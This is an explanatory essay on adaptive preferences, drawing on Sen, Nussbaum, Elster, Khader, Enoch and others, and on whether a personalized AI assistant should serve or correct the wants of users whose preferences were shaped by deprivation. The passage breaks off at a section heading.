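# Adaptive Preferences and Personalized AI: Whether to Serve or Correct What People Want

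## What are adaptive preferences, and why are they a dilemma for personalized AI?

An adaptive preference is a preference shaped by a person's restricted options or poor conditions. A woman who has never had a clinic within reach may not want one, and a worker who has only ever seen men promoted may not think of asking for promotion. From the 1980s onward, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used such cases to criticize a standard way of judging how well people are doing, by how far they get what they want. If people who have little also learn to want little, this measure makes their lives look better than they are.

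The same worry applies to artificial intelligence (AI) that adjusts itself to each user. An AI that tries to benefit a person by serving her wants may help to keep her deprived, but to correct those wants it would need someone else's view of what is good for her.

### Jayamma and Vasanti

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, examines the problem through the lives of two Indian women. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, because she took this to be how things were and would remain. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children from her own wages. She also did all the housework, and none of this struck her as wrong either. Yet Nussbaum describes her as a great defender of her own bodily integrity.

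Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something that came with leaving her own family and depending on a man. She eventually left him, then spent much of her time helping other battered women report their cases and pressing the police to act.

Nussbaum regards Vasanti's adaptation as the shallower of the two. Vasanti had wanted the violence to stop all along, and she wanted more control over her livelihood, but she did not think of her husband as violating her rights. Jayamma did not even have a complaint about her pay. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to help people by finding out what they want. A sympathetic listener could have learned from Vasanti of a wish that her conduct did not show, but might have heard nothing from Jayamma about her pay.

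In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme reached them, they did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent had risen sharply, so the programme would have seemed a failure if judged by discontent alone. Yet the women were glad of the changes and, in Nussbaum's judgment, would not have chosen to go back.

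### Why the deprived may want less

Sen's explanation is that people mostly want what they think they have some chance of getting, because wanting the unattainable invites disappointment. In *The Standard of Living*, lectures he gave at Cambridge in March 1985, he argued that downtrodden people "lack the courage to desire" what luckier people desire with easy confidence, and adjust their desires to what seems feasible. Two people can therefore have their desires equally well fulfilled while one of them lives a far worse life, so we cannot judge how well a person lives only by whether their desires are fulfilled.

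Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, treats the adjustment as a fairly sensible response to bad prospects, because people who see no hope of change spare themselves frustration by taking pleasure in small mercies. The observer is the one who errs, by reading the resulting contentment as evidence that little is wrong. Sen accepts that desires have value as evidence, but objects that they systematically distort comparisons between people, against those who have least.

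Sen drew evidence from a health survey that a public health institute in Calcutta conducted in a nearby area in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. The people surveyed included many widows and widowers. This is very probably the survey that Lal and Seal (1949) published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. By Nussbaum's account of Sen's figures, 45.6% of the widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective label. Yet widows in India tend to be especially deprived in nutrition and health. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept a bad fate express less dissatisfaction, and that a calculus based on satisfaction treats this distortion as the truth.

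A gap of about eighteen to one is hard to dismiss, but its cause is less clear. The figures are self-reports, and as Nussbaum presents it, the claim that the widows were really worse off rests on what is known about widows in general. A widow might also have known that she was unwell and not told the investigator. Some of the gap may come from the men, since Nussbaum remarks that privileged people who are used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented once the person who looked after them is gone. So the survey is good evidence that self-reports can badly mislead about who is worse off, but weaker evidence that adaptation was the reason.

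Sen also considered frequent reports from observers of rural India that a typical village woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it for her whole family. Some scholars inferred that the notion of personal welfare does not apply in such a society. Sen disagreed. He argued that these perceptions vary within a society and can shift quickly when women take paid work or enter politics. They also help to keep inequality going, since a woman who thinks only of her family's welfare is unlikely to contest her share of the food. He added that hunger and disease are bad for her whether or not she would describe them that way.

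### Wants, well-being and capability

Nussbaum distinguishes two senses in which economists use the word "preference". In the sense associated with Paul Samuelson, a preference is whatever a person's choice reveals. In the sense Gary Becker and Sen favour, it is a psychological state that, together with the person's beliefs, explains the choice. Vasanti preferred her marriage in Samuelson's sense for as long as she stayed in it, but in Becker and Sen's sense she wanted the violence to end and stayed because she was terrified of what would become of her if she left. The term "current wants" covers both senses and means what a person now asks for, chooses or approves of, before anyone corrects or idealizes it.

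Desire-satisfaction accounts of well-being hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Adaptation is a problem for these accounts because someone who has learned to want little counts as doing well once she gets it. Defenders usually reply that only a person's idealized preferences should count, meaning those she would have with full information, sound reasoning or better conditions. Objective accounts hold that certain things, such as health or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. They avoid the problem of adaptation, but someone then has to say what the good things are.

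Sen also objected to the idea that desiring things makes them valuable. It is natural to say "I desire this because I value it" and odd to say "I value this because I desire it." If valuing comes first, a person can lose the desire for something through hopelessness and still value it. Sen saw nothing puzzling in someone saying that she still values a thing but has learned to be happy without it. He also rejected happiness as a sufficient measure of well-being, arguing that a poor, overworked and ill person is not doing well just because religion or propaganda has made him satisfied with his lot.

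Sen proposed looking at the life a person leads. He asked his audience to compare two poor men. The richer man buys and eats more food, but he is more undernourished because he has a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease. It would be strange to say that he has the higher standard of living. Income and goods are means, and what a person gets from them depends on their body and their society. Sen called the things a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or able to read, "functionings", and the real ability to achieve them "capabilities". Someone who fasts and someone who has no food both go hungry, but only the one who fasts has the capability to be well nourished.

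An outside standard is any view of what is good for a person that does not depend on what that person wants. "Flourishing" means living well by an outside standard. Two other terms describe how people may use such a standard. Paternalism is interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. A law that bars women from a dangerous job for their own sake is paternalist. Perfectionism is the view that institutions may promote some ways of living because they are objectively better. A government that funds orchestras because it considers music part of a good life is perfectionist, even if it forces no one to attend.

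Nussbaum thinks that making capability the political goal partly answers the charge of paternalism. A state that secures the capability to be well nourished leaves people free to fast. But in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she concedes that this works only "to some extent". Her list of capabilities for governments to secure includes things that many women have not sought, and it relies on an ideal of critical reasoning that many people do not practise.

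In her book, Nussbaum places this position between two extremes. "Subjective welfarism" treats all existing preferences equally and bases social choice on some aggregate of them. It starts from respect for persons, but it gives no grounds for criticizing Jayamma's wages so long as she accepts them. "Platonism" treats what people want as basically irrelevant to what is good. It starts from a concern for justice, but it gives too little weight to what Jayamma and Vasanti themselves think of changes in their lives. Nussbaum doubts that any modern welfare theorist is a thorough platonist, and she finds unqualified welfarists rare. An AI designed to treat whatever a user wants as good for that user would come close to applying subjective welfarism one person at a time.

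### What it means to personalize an AI

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developers then "align" it by training it further so that its answers better fit human values or preferences. They have mostly done this once for everybody. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker" because the feedback used in this training typically came from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a few developers and researchers.

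Personalized alignment, as they define it, adapts the model's output to an individual user. An ordinary model estimates the probability of the next word given the words so far, p(word | text). A personalized model estimates p(word | text, user), so the same question can get different answers for different people. Developers can personalize a model by putting a description of the user in front of every conversation, retraining the model on that user's ratings, or letting it look things up in the user's files. Users may provide the information explicitly, for example by stating a preference, or the system may infer it from how they write and what they ask for.

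Personalization is attractive because people disagree about religion, politics, family and manners, and a single set of defaults will suit some of them better than others. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early system favoured Western and American customs; a personalized system could start from the user's own customs. No company would then have to decide how hundreds of millions of people ought to live. Kirk and colleagues list respect for users' values and greater autonomy among the likely benefits.

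Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalization will bring about what a user would, on reflection, endorse as in her best interest, particularly when a system infers preferences from behaviour. A model can match a user's tone, dialect and politics without any theory of what is good for her. The dilemma arises for a more ambitious design, a purely personalized beneficent AI, which aims to benefit each user and defines benefit entirely by what that user wants. This design is a limiting case, not a description of any product.

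Suppose Jayamma had had such an assistant. It might have helped her stretch her wages and fit the housework around her shifts, in her own language and in a manner she liked. That would have been real help, and she might well have been grateful for it. But she did not object to being paid less than the men, so her wants would have given the assistant no reason to bring it up.

### Gabriel's six targets

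Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, gave an early statement of this problem for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He pointed out that researchers who spoke of aligning AI with "human values" meant quite different things, and he distinguished six possible targets for alignment. He described most of them for the simple case of one person and one AI.

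| Target | What the AI does | Gabriel's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally tells it to do | Literal obedience can go badly wrong, as it did for King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means by the instruction | The intention may be misinformed, irrational or unethical |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows that she prefers | Behaviour is hard to interpret and often a poor guide to her good |
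| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | An informed and consistent person can still have harmful aims |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for the user, objectively speaking | It does not settle conflicts between people or questions of right |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about which values, and about who should choose |

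Adaptive preferences become a problem when an AI relies on revealed preferences, which means it watches what a person does, infers what she seems to be pursuing, and helps her pursue it. Gabriel's first objection to this approach is technical. Many different sets of aims are consistent with the same behaviour, so the inference needs controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Vasanti's staying, for example, was consistent with both contentment and fear.

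Gabriel's philosophical objections would hold even if an AI inferred people's preferences perfectly. People want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction for example. They want to control other people's private lives, and sometimes to hurt others. Their preferences also adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel quoted Sen on how a life of misfortune reconciles people to deprivation. He argued that people who have adapted may want less because they mistakenly think they are entitled to no more, so an AI that responds to their preferences would be acting on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. He added that also consulting people's expressed intentions would not be enough. That seems right, since whatever lowered a person's wants will often have lowered what she says she wants.

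Gabriel's case against informed preferences concerns people with self-destructive or malicious aims, and it doesn't settle whether better information would undo adaptation. He was more hopeful about well-being as a target. He thought most people accept that health, education, relationships and self-worth belong to a good life, and measures based on Sen's capabilities had found some approval across cultures. His doubts about well-being were mainly about groups, because what is in one person's interest may wrong someone else. For a single user whose preferences have adapted, the harder question arises before anyone else's interests are involved. Even if Jayamma and her assistant's designers agreed that fair pay is good, the designers would still have to decide whether the assistant may press the matter when she hasn't raised it.

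Gabriel ultimately favoured values, partly because principles can let a person direct the AI while setting objective limits on what it may do. The task is then to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. This is a reasonable way for many people to share one technology, but the objective limits must still be based on something other than what the user wants.

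### The dilemma in four premises

The argument can be set out so that each step is open to challenge. Four proposals for a middle path each reject a different premise.

1. An AI that aims to benefit a person takes its idea of benefit either wholly from her current wants or partly from elsewhere. *Conversation* denies this. On that proposal the AI holds no finished idea of her good beforehand, and the two of them work one out by exchanging reasons.
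2. If the idea comes wholly from her current wants, and those wants have adapted to deprivation, the AI risks entrenchment: by acting on the wants it makes them more lasting. *Wider options* denies this. An AI could leave her wants uncorrected and enlarge the set of alternatives she can in fact choose from, so that the wants no longer have the same conditions to adapt to.
3. If the idea comes partly from elsewhere, the AI needs an outside standard. *Idealized preference* denies this. What she would want with full information or in better conditions differs from what she wants now, but it is still supposed to be hers.
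4. An AI that relies on an outside standard will at times act against her current wants on an authority she has not given it. *Later approval* denies that this settles the matter. If she comes to endorse the change, her endorsement is supposed to supply the missing authority.

If all four premises hold, an AI that tries to benefit someone with adapted wants must either risk entrenching those wants or impose a judgment that is not hers. These options need not be equally bad. Mildly suggesting that a user look up the legal minimum wage, for example, is a much smaller imposition than refusing to help her until she does.

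The premises also differ in kind. The premise about entrenchment is partly a prediction about what happens to people. Nussbaum reports a mechanism from Gary Becker's 1992 Nobel address that makes it plausible. Members of groups that face prejudice come to expect little of themselves and invest too little in education and training, which makes them less productive and appears to confirm the low expectations. An AI that efficiently helped a girl carry out her plan to leave school early could reinforce that cycle, but we need evidence to know whether real systems have such effects. The claim that any correction needs an outside standard is philosophical, and no experiment could settle it alone.

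A defender of personalized AI could fairly reply that Nussbaum's argument need not apply to personal assistants. She objected to using preferences to choose basic political principles, the kind a constitution guarantees, and allowed that appeals to preference might play a valuable role in other situations. On this view, governments should secure fair wages and protection from violence whatever people have learned to put up with, while an assistant should simply do what its user asks. This division has some appeal where governments do their part, but it offers less to someone in Jayamma's position, whose pay and prospects nobody was correcting and who might have consulted an assistant far more often than she met an official.

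Explaining the dilemma also requires saying which adapted wants are a problem, because people constantly adjust to their circumstances and are often right to. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she does not think anyone should have tried to revive that wish.

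## What makes an adapted preference a bad guide to a person's good?

Philosophers disagree about why Jayamma's acceptance of her wages worries people and Nussbaum's loss of her wish to sing opera does not. Some think the problem is how the preference formed, while others think it is what the person ends up wanting or the injustice that led her to want it. A few doubt that adaptation is the problem at all.

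Their answers are easiest to compare on a few cases. Jayamma's is one, and David Enoch (2020) gives two more in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. In the first, a teenager wants above all to compose great music, finds that she has nowhere near enough talent, takes up philosophy, and in time comes to prefer it even to music. In the second, a young woman grows up in a very conservative society where wives often go short of food so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She goes short too, and prefers it that way. Hardly anyone thinks the teenager needs rescuing, but it is hard to feel comfortable with the wife's preference.

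### Sour grapes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the title's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster used the story to criticize a form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how far they satisfy individual wants. A utilitarian of this kind would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so his exclusion produced the preference that the utilitarian would cite to excuse it.

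Elster locates the fault in how the preference forms. The fox's change of heart happens "behind the back" of the fox, and it relieves the tension of wanting something he can't have. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which a person sees the limits on her options and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. Both processes can produce the same wants, but there are often signs of which one occurred. A person with sour grapes tends to disparage what she can't have and to give up more than her limits require, while a planner is more likely to raise her opinion of what she can have.

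On this account, whether the would-be composer's new preference is a bad guide to her good depends on how she got over music. If she told herself that she would never be great at it and had better learn to love something else, she planned her character. If she slowly persuaded herself that music was shallow, she did what the fox did. Jayamma is harder to classify. Nussbaum describes her as knowing that her wages would not change and wasting no energy on being upset, which sounds more like clear-sightedness than self-deception.

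There is also no sign that Jayamma once wanted equal pay and stopped wanting it, whereas the fox had wanted the grapes a moment earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* contrasts Elster's picture with the preferences that Sen and Nussbaum describe, which people have after lifelong habituation. Someone who has never wanted a thing doesn't need to talk herself out of wanting it, so Enoch doubts that Elster's original idea even applies to cases of oppression, although these now dominate the discussion.

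### Influences that work only while hidden

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Ben Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that sour-grapes thinking damages a person's autonomy, but argues that Elster never properly explained how it differs from character planning. Elster sometimes called sour-grapes thinking a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. He also called it unconscious, but hunger also arises without a conscious decision, and nobody thinks an ordinary wish for dinner threatens autonomy.

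Elster also suggested that drives shape the fox's preferences, while "meta-preferences", or preferences about what to prefer, shape a planner's. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife who was brought up to obey her husband hates washing the dishes, but wishes she did not have such disobedient feelings. If the wish to obey wins, a meta-preference has changed her preference about the dishes, as Elster's account of planning requires. Yet her reluctance to wash up seems more her own than her wish to obey, which may itself be an adaptation to a society where women have few ways to be independent.

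Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. An influence undermines autonomy when it is covert, meaning that it could explain a person's preference only if it stayed hidden from her. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it for its own merits. If they learn about the trick, they will either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the desire as a craving. In both cases, the advertisements no longer fully explain their preference.

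The fox is in the same position as the audience, because he cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. A character planner, by contrast, can know exactly why her wants have changed and still have the new ones. Colburn's test also doesn't rule out a preference just because the person hasn't reflected on it much. A gifted pianist who became a cancer researcher without weighing up the two careers could learn why she did so and carry on.

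This improves on Elster, but it's less clear how much can be learned about a person's good from a preference's covert history. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Donald Bruckner (2011) replied that Colburn's argument does not establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Suppose a man plays the cello out of a rivalry with his brother that he has never noticed. He thinks he plays for love of the sound, and he would give up if he recognized the motive. His weekly quartet may still be the best thing in his life. Colburn can answer that the man lacks independence in this respect, and that independence is valuable. That seems right, but lacking independence here does not make playing the cello bad for him.

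Colburn's test also passes the preferences of people who knowingly adapt to terrible conditions. It therefore works best on the fox and rather badly on the people Sen and Nussbaum were worried about. In a footnote, Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically few options sets out to extinguish every desire that makes her unhappy. This need not be covert. Jayamma could say truthfully that she doesn't think about equal pay because thinking about it would only hurt. The hungry wife might accept a full account of how her society taught wives to eat last, and still agree with what it taught.

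### What the person ends up wanting

On Nussbaum's account, a preference is suspect when a person does not want one of the central capabilities on her list because of injustice, ignorance or unthinking habit. Not wanting adequate food or the chance to work on equal terms can therefore be suspect, but not wanting success as a composer or an opera singer is not, because nobody counts such success as a basic entitlement.

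In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader gives a more exact definition, written with international development work in mind. A preference is "inappropriately adaptive", in her phrase, if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. It formed under conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. There is reason to believe that the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it critically and experiencing better conditions.

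The requirement about basic flourishing excludes the would-be composer, no matter how thoroughly she has deceived herself about music. It also excludes ways of life that are merely unfamiliar to an observer and, because the standard is minimal, people who live decently but could live better.

The requirement about conditions excludes the harmful wants of comfortable people, such as a rich man's wish to drive too fast. Khader says that the preference formed *under* bad conditions, not that the conditions caused it, because she does not want to portray people as mere products of their circumstances. The last requirement excludes people who would keep a commitment that requires sacrifice even after scrutiny and in good conditions, such as a nun who had seen every comfort and still chose a bare cell.

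Khader drops most of what Elster thought essential. On her view, an adaptive preference need not be unconscious or irrational, and the person need not have come to think less of the options she lacks. A woman may reason perfectly well from a bad set of alternatives. Khader also declines to say that such a woman lacks autonomy, since this implies that the defect is in her and suggests that she needs outsiders to decide things for her. That is a good reason for development workers to choose their words carefully, but it can't show that the woman's preference is autonomous. Enoch makes the general point that the harm done by announcing a conclusion may justify keeping quiet about it without giving us any reason to disbelieve it.

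The hungry wife clearly meets Khader's first two conditions, but whether she meets the third depends on a prediction about her. If her upbringing has shaped her so completely that nothing could persuade her to eat, her preference is no longer inappropriately adaptive by this definition, even though hers seems to be the worst case. Khader acknowledges that people who really do not want to flourish are difficult for her theory. Jayamma's case shows a different limit. Poverty that leaves a family short of necessities conflicts with basic flourishing, but it is less obvious that unequal pay alone does. A minimal standard is easier for people from different cultures to accept, partly because it leaves out complaints like unequal pay.

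### The injustice that shaped the preference

Enoch first asks what an adapted preference is a preference *over*. Suppose the teenager had ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third. If composing becomes unavailable and she chooses philosophy, her ranking hasn't adapted, because she already preferred philosophy to law. It adapts only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would now choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. If she changes her ranking because she learns that composing would require more sacrifices than she had thought, for example in her personal relationships, that isn't adaptation either, because she has an ordinary reason to reconsider.

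Many supposed examples of adaptive preference look different after this clarification. John Stuart Mill wrote that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages voluntarily. Enoch observes that a woman might prefer being a third wife to being unmarried in the same community without preferring it to life in a more equal society. If it is her best available option, taking it away without changing anything else would harm her further. Similarly, Jayamma's acceptance of her wages is adaptive in Enoch's sense only if she would still favour the existing pay scale when offered an equal one.

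Enoch then asks whether adaptive preferences, in this stricter sense, are irrational. He compares them to a belief held for money. If someone pays you to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to believe it but no evidence that it's true. Likewise, the misery of wanting something unattainable is a reason to stop wanting it, but it isn't evidence about whether the thing is worth having. Philosophers call these reasons of the wrong kind. Enoch thinks that adapting may sometimes be an important way of surviving oppression, and he does not conclude that people should resist it.

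This diagnosis seems to explain most directly why an adapted preference is a bad guide. A preference normally carries some information about its object because it responds to what the object is like. A preference that responds to the pain of going without the object carries much less. This also applies to deliberate character planning if the planner ends up ranking the available thing above the unavailable one. So Elster's distinction between planning and self-deception does not separate the preferences that are good evidence from those that are bad evidence.

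Enoch does not stop there, because a preference that is irrational in this way is no less a person's own. He wants to explain why the hungry wife, in going without food, does not seem to be the author of her life. He distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say, and nonalienation is living by one's own values and deep commitments. The wife has sovereignty, but he thinks she lacks nonalienation. He reaches this explanation by rejecting three others.

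Harry Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. The hungry wife may endorse hers wholeheartedly, but Enoch thinks this shows how deep the oppression goes. Another explanation of why her desire is not her own is that going hungry is too bad a thing to want autonomously, but a woman might make the same sacrifice purely out of love in a society where nobody expected it, and then the desire could be fully her own. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad wants with good ones, the new wants would not be hers just because they were good. A third explanation is that the preference came from coercion or manipulation. Enoch doubts that either can be defined without moral terms, and nobody need have coerced or manipulated the wife.

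The remaining option is to judge a preference's history in moral terms. According to Enoch, a preference is less than fully a person's own if injustice towards her shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's preference passes this test because nobody wronged him. It would fail if he had been entitled to the grapes and someone had wrongly kept them from him. The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes cases such as a kidnap victim who spends years locked in a room with a piano and comes to love playing it. The kidnapping led to her love of the piano, but the injustice of it played no part in shaping that love. The loss of autonomy grows with the seriousness of the injustice and with how much it shaped the preference.

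The criterion gives plausible verdicts on the would-be composer, whom nobody has wronged, and on the hungry wife, but it does less well with hardship that is nobody's fault. Suppose two villages lack clean water, one because of a drought and the other because a landowner has illegally diverted the river, and people in both stop wanting it. On Enoch's view, the preferences in the drought village may have no autonomy deficit at all, provided that the villagers feel no inner conflict about them. He accepts a similar verdict about a man who has learned to settle for little because of poverty that is nobody's fault. Enoch may be right about who authored the preferences, but clean water would do both villages the same good, so the criterion can't be a general test of when people's wants are a bad guide to their good. Rosa Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*,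 places requirements on the options available to a person and none on what she ends up preferring, and an account of that kind can treat the two villages alike.

Vasanti's later work for other battered women raises the opposite difficulty. Her wish to help them was presumably shaped by the injustice she suffered, precisely because it was unjust, yet few people would call the wish any less her own. Enoch could reply that the wish is not a response to something she couldn't have. He also allows that people can make a preference their own by understanding where it came from and then endorsing it. That fits Vasanti well, but the hungry wife may say that she has done the same. Enoch suggests that an endorsement counts only if the motives behind it are free of the defect, and he concedes that this idea needs much more detail.

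Richard Pettigrew (2024) notes in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that, on Enoch's account, actions with an autonomy deficit lose some but not all of their usual protection against interference by others. Enoch thinks that stopping the wife from giving away her food might still violate her sovereignty. He also claims only that her choice lacks the special value that comes from authoring one's own life, not that what she chose is bad for her.

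### Do the deprived really prefer what they have?

H. E. Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that people's preferences in the standard examples have not changed, contrary to what all these accounts assume. Baber thinks these accounts confuse preference with desire. A desire in the relevant sense is a felt yearning that frustrates a person if it goes unsatisfied. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given adequate information. Baber, a dieter, has trained away the craving for bread and cheese and goes for the vegetables out of habit, but would go back to cheese at once if it stopped being fattening.

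On this reading, Jayamma prefers a better job to her present one, but if she has to keep her present job, she would rather not resent it. She can't get a better job, so she settles for avoiding the resentment. Vasanti preferred a home without beatings to one with them, and preferred either to destitution. She stayed because she had good reason to think her parents' family would not take her back, though she turned out to be wrong. Baber concludes that both women were badly off by the standard of their own preferences. A theory that measures people's good by their preferences can therefore condemn their situation and recommend better options without appealing to a list of capabilities.

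Baber's account is also less critical of the fox. Baber values autonomy only for the satisfaction it brings, and sees nothing wrong with self-deception that spares the fox pointless frustration. It may even work better than character planning, because it takes less effort. But the fox would still be better off with the grapes, because he would jump for them if they came within reach.

Some evidence seems to count against Baber. In a number of countries, many women tell interviewers that a husband can be justified in beating his wife, and in Rwanda 96% did. Baber suspects that many were reporting what the local code permits, which people who have never met another code may not separate from what is right. The share of women who agreed fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39% to 10% in Benin over a similar period. Wealth and education beyond primary school were the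 best predictors of rejecting wife-beating, whereas in many countries paid work made no difference or went with greater acceptance. Baber concludes that the women had lacked information about how other people live. The figures fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with the view that education changed what women valued, because a survey of opinions can't show what the respondents had preferred all along.

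Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change under pressure. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, hostages became attached to the robbers and were not eager to escape when they had the chance. One begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. The women in Nussbaum's desert village, by contrast, petitioned for clean water once they thought they might get it. Baber takes this as a sign that they had preferred clean water from the start, and argues that real adaptation is rare among deprived women.

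Baber's case is persuasive about Vasanti, and it shows how much Nussbaum inferred from Jayamma's silence, although Baber also infers that Jayamma would jump at a better job. The best reply is that Baber defends a different theory from the one being challenged. Baber says the preferences that matter are informed ones, including those a person would have if she knew about other moral codes. These idealized preferences can differ greatly from what she currently wants. If the hungry wife learned all there was to know and still gave her food away, Baber would have to say that going hungry was better for her. Baber allows that women like this may exist, so the defence relies on there being few of them.

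Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), goes further and argues that adaptation itself does not explain why such preferences trouble us. The would-be composer and the hungry wife lend him some support, since both may have adapted but only the wife's preferences trouble us. People can also have equally worrying preferences without any shortage of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example of a successful and popular student who feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money on cosmetics and on reshaping her hair and body. She has plenty of alternatives, but we may worry about her for much the same reasons.

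Dorsey's opponents can reply that adaptation still matters as evidence. If a diner says she never wanted the fish just after the waiter has said there is none left, her remark is poor evidence about the fish. When a preference has changed with the available options, we have a reason to rely on it less, as Enoch's point about the wrong kind of reasons would suggest. But opponents who reply this way concede a lot to Dorsey. Advertising and flattery can also make preferences poor evidence, and a preference that is poor evidence may still be for something good. Adaptation is a reason to reexamine what someone wants, but other considerations have to settle whether getting it would be good for her.

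### What an AI designer could use

The accounts ask for very different things from an AI that has to decide how far to trust a user's current wants.

| What makes the preference suspect | Would-be composer | Hungry wife | Jayamma | What the AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It formed unconsciously or covertly | Only if she fooled herself | Only if learning its origin would undo it | Probably not suspect | Facts about how the preference formed |
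| She does not want a central capability, because of injustice, ignorance or habit | Not suspect | Suspect | Suspect | A list of central capabilities |
| It meets Khader's three conditions | Not suspect | Suspect if she might be persuaded | Suspect as regards poverty, less clearly as regards unequal pay | A minimal idea of flourishing |
| Injustice towards her shaped it | Not suspect | Suspect | Suspect if she would turn down equal pay | A view of justice |
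| She would choose otherwise if informed | Not suspect, unless she would still choose music | Suspect only if information would change her mind | Suspect if she would take a better job | A prediction of her informed choice |

Process accounts come closest to working without an outside standard. An assistant could ask a user how she came to a view, and whether she would keep it if she knew the full explanation, without having any opinion about how she should live. This still assumes that autonomy is worth protecting, and Colburn admits that his account won't persuade someone who rejects that ideal. The assistant would also wrongly flag people like the cellist and miss those who have knowingly resigned themselves to their circumstances.

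Relying on informed preference also seems to require no view of what is good. Enoch's question about which alternatives a preference compares is useful here. An assistant that records only that Jayamma is content with her job has learned very little, because the record leaves out the alternatives. It could ask whether she would want the same pay as the men if the kiln offered it. If she said yes, the assistant would have found something she wants and could help her pursue it without correcting her.

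Enoch's own criterion requires a theory of justice rather than a theory of flourishing, but a user's wants can't supply that either. He thinks obvious injustices will usually be enough to apply the criterion, and lower pay for heavier work may be one. But a designer who built this judgment into an assistant would be relying on a moral standard that Jayamma, as Nussbaum describes her, did not apply to her own case.

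Process accounts also apply to any remedy for an adapted preference. Suppose an assistant steered the hungry wife towards eating more by a method that worked only while she didn't notice it. By Colburn's test, her new preference would be as defective as the fox's, even if she ate much better.

If the assistant instead tells her everything openly and she still gives her food away, neither the covertness test nor the informed-choice test gives a reason to correct her preference. To conclude that she is still badly off, the assistant would have to hold that being well nourished is good for her whether or not she wants it.

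## How common are adaptive preferences, and can an AI recognize one?

The debate about adaptive preferences centers on a handful of people, some of them invented, but a designer needs to know how many users resemble them. If few people have learned to want too little, an assistant that takes contentment at face value will seldom be wrong, and one that looks for adaptation will mostly insult people. Nobody has measured the number directly, because that would require knowing what people would choose if they had options they now lack. Researchers have instead measured related things, mainly what disadvantaged people aspire to and how satisfied they say they are.

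### What disadvantaged people aspire to

Tania Burchardt's *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets* (2009) draws on the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in a single week of that year. She used what they said in 1986, aged 16, about the education and jobs they hoped for. Her indicators of disadvantage included poor housing, family money troubles, a health problem and low achievement at school. She found that background and experience had shaped the aspirations of those who had any. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, highlights a further finding that, among teenagers who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did.

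Burchardt used this finding to criticize the capability approach. A girl who could stay at school but leaves has the capability to be educated, so an observer who looks only at capabilities will conclude that she left by free choice. Burchardt concluded that the observer should also ask what options the girl had earlier, when she formed her goals.

The study shows that wants vary with disadvantage, but it is weaker evidence about why. Someone who qualifies for further study may still be unable to afford it, especially if their family needs a second wage. Burchardt had figures for family income, but only in bands and without adjustment for household size. She also acknowledged that people from working-class backgrounds may have good reasons to value a life without higher education. Nor does a pattern across a cohort show which members have adapted their preferences. If a 16-year-old from a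 poor family tells an assistant that she wants to leave school, her background makes adaptation more likely, but she may want to leave because she would like to be an electrician.

The development researcher David Clark reviewed the evidence on poor people's wants and hopes in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* (2009). He judged that it "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument" and was not always easy to interpret. He thought adaptation was far from universal and, where it occurred, seemed to take a much less damaging form than the one philosophers describe.

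### Whether the poor grow content

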